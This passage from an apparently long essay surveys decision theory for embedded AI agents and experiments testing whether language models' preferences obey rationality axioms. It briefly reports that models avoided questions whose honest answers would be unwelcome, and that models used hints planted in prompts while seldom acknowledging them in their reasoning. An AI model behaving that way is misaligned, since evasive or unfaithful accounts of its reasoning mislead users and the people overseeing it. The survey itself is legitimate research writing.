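A ranking of policies would not have this problem, because each policy leads to a definite lottery over rewards, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to such lotteries. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work showed that a learner that assigns values directly to policies converges to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers. In the example with the copies, such a learner would choose to be nice. But there are far more policies than acts, and Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical it is to learn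 the value of a policy.

### Three rules for a sequence of acts

Bell and colleagues' learners have no model of their environment. Everitt and colleagues had earlier asked how an agent with an accurate model should plan when some hidden fact s, such as a prediction or a gene, influences both its acts and its observations. Let h be the history of acts and observations so far, a the next act, e the next observation and π the policy the agent will follow afterwards. All three of their rules use the formula

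V(h, a) = Σ P*(e) × [u(e) + V(hae, a′)],

where the sum runs over e, and a′ is the act that π prescribes after the history hae. The value is zero once the agent's fixed lifetime is over. The rules differ in the probability P*(e).

- Action-evidential: P*(e) = P(e | h, a) = Σ P(s | h, a)P(e | s, h, a). The next act is evidence about the hidden fact.
- Policy-evidential: P*(e) = P(e | h, a, π) = Σ P(s | h, a, π)P(e | s, h, a, π). Everything the agent would do later is evidence as well.
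- Causal: P*(e) = P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h)P(e | s, h, a). Only past acts and observations are evidence.

The sums on the right run over s. There is only one causal rule because intervening on the whole policy gives the same predictions as intervening on the next act.

The two evidential rules can disagree. Suppose a program will face a task on Tuesday in which being careful earns 1 and being careless earns 0. On Monday it can take a sure payment of 6 or a ticket that immediately pays 10 if a copy of the program was careful in the same task last week. The program assigns probability 0.5 to the copy having been careful, 0.9 conditional on being careful on Tuesday, and 0.1 conditional on being careless. Its choice on Monday gives it no evidence about the copy.

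Under all three rules, the program is careful on Tuesday, because that earns more whatever the copy did. Under the action-evidential and causal rules, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6 and the sure payment is worth 6 + 1 = 7, so the program takes the payment. Under the policy-evidential rule, its plan to be careful is already evidence on Monday. The ticket is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, so the program takes the ticket.

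Everitt and colleagues' examples raise doubts about each rule. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, an agent following either evidential rule chooses not to look, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents. In a second example, an agent following the causal rule pays $300,000, before the prediction is made, for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. In a third, a parasite makes people more likely to pet kittens, and a doctor can remove it. The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it would not pet a kitten if it met one, which it treats as evidence that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues judge a rule by how much utility its followers get, and conclude that neither the causal nor the evidential approach is the final answer.

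What the causal rule recommends also depends on how the theorist divides uncertainty between hidden facts and chance. If the second copy's act is a hidden fact, the first copy should be nasty under the causal rule. If the model instead has no hidden facts, and the second copy's act is a chance event that matches the first copy's with probability 0.9, then being nice is worth 4.5 and being nasty 1.6, as under the evidential rule. The probabilities of acts and observations are the same in both models. Savage's theory had a similar problem, since its recommendations depended on which columns the theorist chose. Everitt and colleagues say that no general principle is known for dividing uncertainty between hidden facts and chance.

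Everitt and colleagues must assign every act a positive probability in their model so that the agent can condition on it. But they also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, so its credences about its own acts are partly a technical device and do not fully describe what it will do. They add that their agents do not model the environment as containing themselves, so the causal graphs omit the purely logical connection between two runs of the same code.

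### One model of the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues replace the accurate model with one that the agent has to learn. Their embedded Bayesian agent considers many possible "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's acts as well as to its observations. The agent gives each universe λ a weight w(λ) and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every act and every observation. After the act a, for example,

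w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)/P(a | h),

where P averages the predictions of all the universes by weight. P(a | h) is the agent's model of itself, and P(e | h, a) is its model of the environment.

Suppose the first copy considers two universes equally likely. In one, the shared program is nice with probability 0.95 on each run, and in the other with probability 0.05. Within each universe, the copies draw independently. But if the first copy is nice, it raises its probability for the first universe to 0.95, and the probability that the second copy is nice becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Being nice is worth about 4.5 and being nasty about 1.6. An agent that learned about its environment only from observations would leave the probability that the second copy is nice at 0.5, and value the two acts at 2.5 and 4. The correlation therefore comes from the agent's uncertainty about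 which program the copies share, not from any influence between them.

An embedded best response is a policy π that, after every history, maximizes the expected value of

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁, r₂, … are future rewards, γ is a discount factor below 1, π supplies the acts and P(e | h, a) supplies the observations. This is the action-evidential rule with a learned model. Every act must have a positive probability after every history, which Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". One universe in which everything happens at random is enough to provide it.

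They give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It allows kinds of cooperation that the causal rule excludes, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. A causalist will not accept the first reason, because the dispute is about whether cooperating with a copy is rational. The second is a good reason to expect people to build such agents, but it doesn't show that the agents choose well.

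The paper's listed contributions are definitions and theorems, not experiments. One theorem is that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. Another is that if such agents play a repeated game and can see each other's actions, they eventually come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens.

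The agents' initial beliefs can determine which equilibrium they reach. In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play a game in which each scores 2 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being its copy and the remaining probability to the other being an independent program. Being nice scores 1 more than being nasty against a copy and 1 less against an independent program, so an agent is nice once α exceeds 1/2.

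Suppose α is 0.2, and an independent program would be nasty in all of the first k rounds with probability 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ. Both agents start nasty, and each round in which their acts match makes it more likely that one is a copy of the other.

| Rounds of both being nasty | Chance that an independent program would do this | Probability of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.20 |
| **1** | 0.525 | 0.32 |
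| **2** | 0.288 | 0.47 |
| **3** | 0.169 | 0.60 |

From the fourth round on, both agents are nice. If α had been below about 0.048, they would have stayed nasty forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a high α, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. A high α is reasonable for copies of a program, but the agents' cooperation then depends on a prior that their experience might not have corrected.

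An observer also could not tell from the agents' behaviour that they reason evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents with separate models of themselves and their environment can learn to cooperate in the same way if they believe that the environment copies their acts. These agents falsely believe that their cooperation causes the other agent to cooperate.

Equilibrium is even less informative in more general environments, where agents must also learn what their rewards depend on. For any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Always taking the $5 bill in the five-and-ten problem can therefore be an equilibrium, and learning does not change this policy unless the agent explores enough.

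### An agent that has to predict its later acts

Such an agent's hypotheses must include the true universe, which contains the agent itself, and this is hard to arrange. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts acts and observations together. Its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour, and it can fail to learn after certain unlucky sequences of acts. Reflective oracles remove this obstacle but require unlimited computation. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) combined them with the causal rule.

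Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines them with an evidential rule that plans only one step ahead. The agent picks the act a with the highest expected total reward given h and a, and predicts its later acts instead of planning them. Wyeth does this because an agent may lose control of itself. Suppose radiation in some rooms of a nuclear disaster site can flip bits in a cleaning robot's memory and make it misbehave. A robot that plans all its future acts will keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, while a robot that predicts its later acts can learn to stay out.

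The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself even when it should. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0 and drowning −10. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability p, jumping has an expected value of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, so it jumps only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. At p = 0.8 it stays on shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

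Wyeth therefore adds a self-trust assumption. The agent must give a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that combines the true environment with the agent's own rule for choosing. Wyeth tried to prove that for small enough δ, such an agent does nearly as well as possible in a deterministic environment, but later marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of acts it would not take, and Wyeth doubts the theorem is true as stated.

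The swimmer shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gives 0.99 to the correct hypothesis about itself and its environment, and 0.01 to one on which it jumps and sinks. If its rule tells it to stay, the first hypothesis gives jumping probability zero. When the agent supposes that it jumps, only the second hypothesis remains, so it values jumping at −10. It therefore stays, as the first hypothesis predicted, and never swims.

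Meulemans and colleagues face a related difficulty with agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Their proof that these agents approach optimal planning assumes that an agent's self-model does not become a much worse guide to the best possible value when the agent acts in ways it normally wouldn't. They show this condition fails for their broadest class of hypotheses. Agents that plan further and further ahead as they learn do not need this condition.

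### How much of Jeffrey's theory these agents satisfy

Everitt, Meulemans, Wyeth and their colleagues start from probabilities and rewards rather than preferences, and none of them proves a representation theorem. We can still ask which axioms the resulting preferences obey.

An agent that ranks lotteries over whole histories by expected reward satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by construction. Savage's formula, with the hidden facts as states, fits the causal rule for a single choice but not the evidential rules, because those let the probabilities of the facts vary with the act.

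Jeffrey's formula fits some evidential agents better than others, as the ticket example shows. The program gives itself an even chance of being careful on Tuesday, so the desirability of "I take the ticket" is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, the value that Wyeth's one-step rule assigns to the ticket. The desirability of "I take the ticket and will be careful" is 10, the value under the policy-evidential rule. The action-evidential rule's value of 6 matches neither, because it is calculated on the assumption that the program will be careful, but without accounting for what this implies about the copy. The embedded best response uses conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey does, but when it plans several steps ahead, the value of an act may likewise match neither the act's desirability nor that of the whole plan.

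An agent that did rank every possible proposition about its history by desirability would satisfy averaging and impartiality, since any ranking that comes from Jeffrey's formula does. But Bolker's theorem also requires an atomless algebra, in which every possible proposition can be split further. Everitt and colleagues' agents have a finite lifetime with finitely many acts and observations, so their histories can't be split indefinitely. Meulemans and colleagues allow endless histories, but if a deterministic universe has positive weight, a single history has positive probability, and propositions about acts and observations can't divide it. Adding coin tosses that leave no trace in the history would fix this.

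Even then, the ranking would not determine the agent's probabilities, because Meulemans and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1, so desirabilities are bounded. An engineer who built the agent could instead read its credences about its own acts from its self-model.

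## Testing a language model's preferences against the axioms

Researchers test a language model's preferences by asking it to choose, because it has no separate self-model for an engineer to read. They ask each question many times because models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The table lists questions relevant to the main axioms.

| Axiom | What to ask | What counts against it |
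|---|---|---|
| **Transitivity** | A or B? B or C? A or C? | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| **Completeness** | A or B, then a slightly better A or B? | no stable choice in either case |
| **Independence** | lottery L or M, then each mixed equally with N? | the order reverses |
| **Sure-thing principle** | two bets that pay the same if it stays dry, then with that shared prize changed? | the order reverses |
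| **Averaging** | A, B, or "A or B, you are not told which"? | "A or B" ranks above both or below both |

Continuity is harder to test. If no lottery the researcher tries matches the middle outcome, a lottery with longer odds still might.

### From repeated choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options. They tested 23 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o.

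To turn the answers into utilities, they used a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a number that varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to some of the choices and checked how well they predicted the rest.

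Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models did better on every measure of coherence. The probability that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, and fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The researchers also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The difference between the two was smaller in larger models.

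The lottery result is encouraging, but it is an imperfect test of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure the distance between two outcomes with lotteries, whereas Thurstone's method measures it by how consistently the agent chooses one over the other. Suppose a model chooses Bangkok over Amsterdam 84% of the time and Cardiff over Bangkok 84% of the time. If the variances are equal, Thurstone's method places Bangkok halfway between the other two. The same model might be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, which would place Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The two scales differ even though the model has violated no axiom. A more direct test is to mix each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, and check whether the model's preference between them changes. *Sparks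 of Rationality* (2026) evaluates reasoning models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence.

Other studies use names similar to those of the axioms for different conditions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures "completeness" by the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer, so a model could satisfy it while choosing among them at random. The paper also tests the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which concerns adding options to a menu, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries.

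### When the order of the options decides

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. As evidence, they show that utilities fit the answers much better after averaging over both orders, which turns a constant "A" into an even split between the two options.

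The same answers could come from a gap in the model's preferences. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $4,000 to the car, assuming it prefers more money to less. If it still answers "A" at $4,000, whichever option is listed first, it resembles the agent with no view about Cardiff. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but a forced choice between two options cannot distinguish indifference from a missing preference.

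A preference for options listed in a particular position can also look like intransitivity. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the researcher randomizes the order and asks about each pair once. The model is then equally likely to choose either option in a pair. The three pairs in a triple have eight equally likely sets of answers, two of which are cycles, so about a quarter of triples will appear cyclic.

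Position bias affects the best replication with newer models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models that most strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was only −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. For choices between occupational tasks, the correlation without strongly biased models was −0.25, also not significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the choices, but the filtered figures are more informative about whether a model has an underlying ranking, and they support the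 trend less firmly.

### One ranking or several

Some inconsistency remains even when researchers control for order. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. They used four wordings, presented the options in both orders, and gave them random labels.

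Chawla and colleagues tested whether models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that usually picks X over Y and Y over Z should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes the more consistent of those two choices. A model that follows a single ranking with some noise meets this condition if the noise is the same for every item. The models violated it more than such noise could explain, even among answers to the same wording in the same order.

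A violation of strong stochastic transitivity does not quite refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose the utilities of X, Y and Z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 9. The model then predicts a choice of X over Y 92% of the time, Y over Z 63% of the time, and X over Z only 74% of the time, whereas strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% for the last pair. But the model can't produce a cycle in which each choice is the more frequent one. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

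They suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each transitive. Suppose it uses A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B equally often. Two thirds of the time, it then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. For comparisons of people, the best description of DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.9 equally common rankings. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for people but about three for jokes. Where several rankings are needed, the theorems fail in the most serious way for the model as a whole, although each ranking could have its own utility function. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the result may not apply to those.

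Rewording a question can also change the preferences a model reports. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and several phrasings. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds large inconsistencies between a model's answers to different forms of question about items and prices. It recommends checking a model's judgements against people's where possible, while noting that people are inconsistent too. A stable ranking under one form of question is therefore weak evidence that the model will give the same ranking under another.

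### Stating a preference and acting on it

Most of these experiments record what a model picks when its choice has no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models endorse in general with their decisions in detailed scenarios, but Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios are still hypothetical. In their experiments, the model has to start the task it chooses, and they still found clear preferences. For example, models chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

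In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

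| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| **High-ranked or low-ranked outcome** | 51.2% |
| **Plea for extra effort or none** | 76.8% |
| **Harmful outcome or none** | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other two rule out some simple explanations, since the models were able to write better and their work did change when the stated consequence was harmful.

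This counts against the further premise, which Meacham and Weisberg question, that the utilities in a representation measure how strongly the agent desires things. It does not count against the axioms, which concern only the ranking. The utilities might still measure desire if the models did not expect extra effort to improve their chances. Even so, an auditor who used these utilities to predict how hard a model would work would have predicted wrongly.

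### A test of averaging

None of these studies tests averaging, the central axiom of the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem, on its own. Mazeika and colleagues come closest by comparing a model's utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with its average utility for wins by the individual candidates. They find that the difference shrinks as models become more capable.

This difference can be the same size whether or not averaging holds. Suppose a Democratic win would be a win for one of two equally likely candidates, and the model values a Democratic win at 5. If it values the candidates' individual wins at 2 and 6, the average is 4, so 5 is off by 1 but lies between the two values, as averaging requires. If it values them at 3.9 and 4.1, the average and the error are the same, but 5 is higher than both values, which violates averaging.

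In a direct test, we would measure three values on one scale. Let A be "the grant goes to a clinic" and B be "the grant goes to a school", where only one of them can receive it. Suppose we match each against lotteries and find that the model values A at 30 and B at 50. We then ask about "the grant goes to the clinic or the school, and you are not told which".

| Value of "A or B" | Result | Implied probability of A, given "A or B" |
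|---|---|---|
| **42** | passes | 0.4 |
| **31** | passes | 0.95 |
| **20** | fails | none |
| **60** | fails | none |

The question must not state odds, since that would turn the proposition into a lottery. The researcher also has to allow for noise. If we ask the model to choose between "A or B" and B 200 times, half in each order, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Choosing "A or B" 70% of the time would be a clear failure, but 53% could be noise.

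A model can appear to violate averaging when it hasn't, for two reasons. It might read "A or B" as a choice between them, and value having that choice above both. It might also dislike not knowing which is true, in which case a value of 20 would reflect that dislike. To check for the second, we can ask how much the model values "the grant goes to the clinic, but you learn only that it went to the clinic or the school", and ask the same about the school. Averaging applies to these more detailed propositions, so "A or B, you are not told which" should rank between them.

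A model's preferences could satisfy averaging without fitting any single probability function. Suppose A is worth 30, B is worth 50, and a third possible recipient, C, is worth 90. If "A or B" is worth 42, the odds of A to B are 2 to 3. If "B or C" is worth 66, the odds of B to C are 3 to 2. A and C are then equally likely, so "A or C" should be worth 60. A value of 80 would still satisfy averaging, because it lies between 30 and 90, but no single probability function would fit all three answers. The impartiality axiom in Bolker's theorem rules out this kind of conflict. Testing for the conflict in this way requires a reliable numerical scale, whereas testing averaging requires only the preference order.

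We have reason to expect some failures of the second kind. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answers from separate runs are consistent with each other, for example whether it gives "A and B" a probability no higher than A. In August 2026, the best models were well short of full consistency on the 567 constraints checked.

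### Can a model predict its own acts?

Jeffrey and Bolker's framework also requires the agent to assign a probability to its own act. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could after training on the same facts about it. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to its own behaviour.

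Later work disputes this interpretation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* notes that two models can differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one may predict better for reasons unrelated to introspection. It therefore compares nearly identical models, and finds that a model's judgements about sentences match the probabilities it assigns to them no better than they match another model's probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related argument, that models predict any similar model well and that each model is simply most similar to itself.

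*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes another experiment, whose result is harder to explain by similarity. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using random weights for the options' attributes, then asked them in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered. The answers correlated with the true weights at about 0.5, while guesses by models without this training were nearly uncorrelated with them. But fine-tuning may also have stored a fact about the weights that the model could recall without examining how it decides. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes the stricter criterion that the decision and the report about it share computational structure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) judged the evidence for privileged access mixed.

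Privileged access matters less for act credences than this debate suggests, because a model can base a credence in "I do X" on introspection or on general knowledge about similar models. These experiments show that models can make such predictions when asked separately. They do not show that a model has the credence while it is choosing, and defenders of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction deny that it does.

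A more relevant experiment would check whether the model's self-prediction fits its beliefs about its copies. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to being nice itself, and probability 0.9 to a copy matching it, whichever act it picks. It should then give the copy a 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 chance of being nice. An answer of 0.9 would suggest that it had given the conditional probability instead of the overall one. Because the evidence on self-reports is mixed, a single self-prediction is also a weak basis for choosing among Bolker's equivalent descriptions.

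### Choices that are evidence about a copy

Current models understand Newcomb-like problems well. According to Epoch AI, the DTBench benchmark has 407 multiple-choice questions about such problems with objectively correct answers, and another 130 that ask for the model's own view. Random guessing scores 40% on the 407, and Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scores 98%. On questions about the model's own view, Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models leaned more towards the evidential rule, and Anthropic later found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

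A model can recommend a rule without following it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | from always defecting to always cooperating, by 60–80% |
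| **GPT 5.4 mini** | always defects |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, never at 100% |
| **GPT-4o** | mixes throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The first six models behave as if their own act were evidence about the other player's. If the states are the other player's acts and a model's utility is its own score, defecting is better in every state, so Savage's theorem can't represent these models' choices. GPT 5.4 mini fits the causal rule, but so would a model that ignored the signal. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits neither rule on the simplest reading of similarity, since stronger correlation should never make cooperation less attractive.

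The models' utilities might instead give more weight to the welfare of players like themselves, with the probabilities unchanged. In the models' written reasoning, Kundu and colleagues found that appeals to the model's own payoff were common and appeals to the welfare of both players were rare. This favours the evidential reading, but written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what produced a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

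Some of the behaviour looks more like a reaction to the word "similarity" than a calculation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when told that the similarity score was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure in terms of difference instead.

Even a model that calculates carefully has to decide what the similarity score means. With the payoffs of our two program copies, if a score of 70% means a 70% chance that the two players act alike, being nice is worth 3.5 and being nasty 2.8. Many models instead assumed that a player who did not match them would follow its own rational strategy and be nasty. Under that assumption, being nice is still worth 3.5 but being nasty is worth only 1, and being nice becomes better above 20% similarity instead of 64%. We can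 therefore infer a model's beliefs from the score at which it starts being nice only if we know how it interprets the score.

### Inferring goals from behaviour alone

All these experiments treat a model's answer as a preference, or at least as good evidence of one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* treats an answer as just another output. It describes a theorist who knows how a system would respond, perhaps randomly, to any sequence of inputs, and who asks which pairs of environment and goal would make that behaviour optimal. The goal is an event, and the system is optimal if it maximizes the probability that the event happens at least once. The environment represents what the system believes, so it need not resemble the real one.

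This removes the need to assume access to preferences, but it leaves the description almost unconstrained. For any deterministic behaviour, there is an environment and goal for which it is the only optimal behaviour. One such environment makes success impossible as soon as the system does anything else. We could therefore describe a program that always answers "A" as indifferent between the options, or as believing that any other answer would prevent it from reaching its goal. Bolker's theorem also allows several descriptions of one agent, but a simple formula relates them. Here the descriptions can be completely different, and the framework has no way of ranking them.

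Random behaviour, such as that of a language model that samples its outputs, is never uniquely optimal in this framework unless we limit what the system can do, because if a random mixture of behaviours is optimal, so is each behaviour in the mixture. The absent-minded driver is an exception because he lacks the memory to carry out some of the behaviours in his mixture.

In this framework, an observer can also easily misread a system's beliefs. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed once. It has a 0.9 chance of succeeding immediately and entering environment X, and otherwise it enters environment Y without having succeeded. It can't tell which environment it is in, and success now requires act A in X and act B in Y. The system should choose B, because a second success adds nothing. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this choice might conclude that it expected to be in Y, although it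 considers X nine times as likely. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to know the system's goal, which the choice of B does not reveal.
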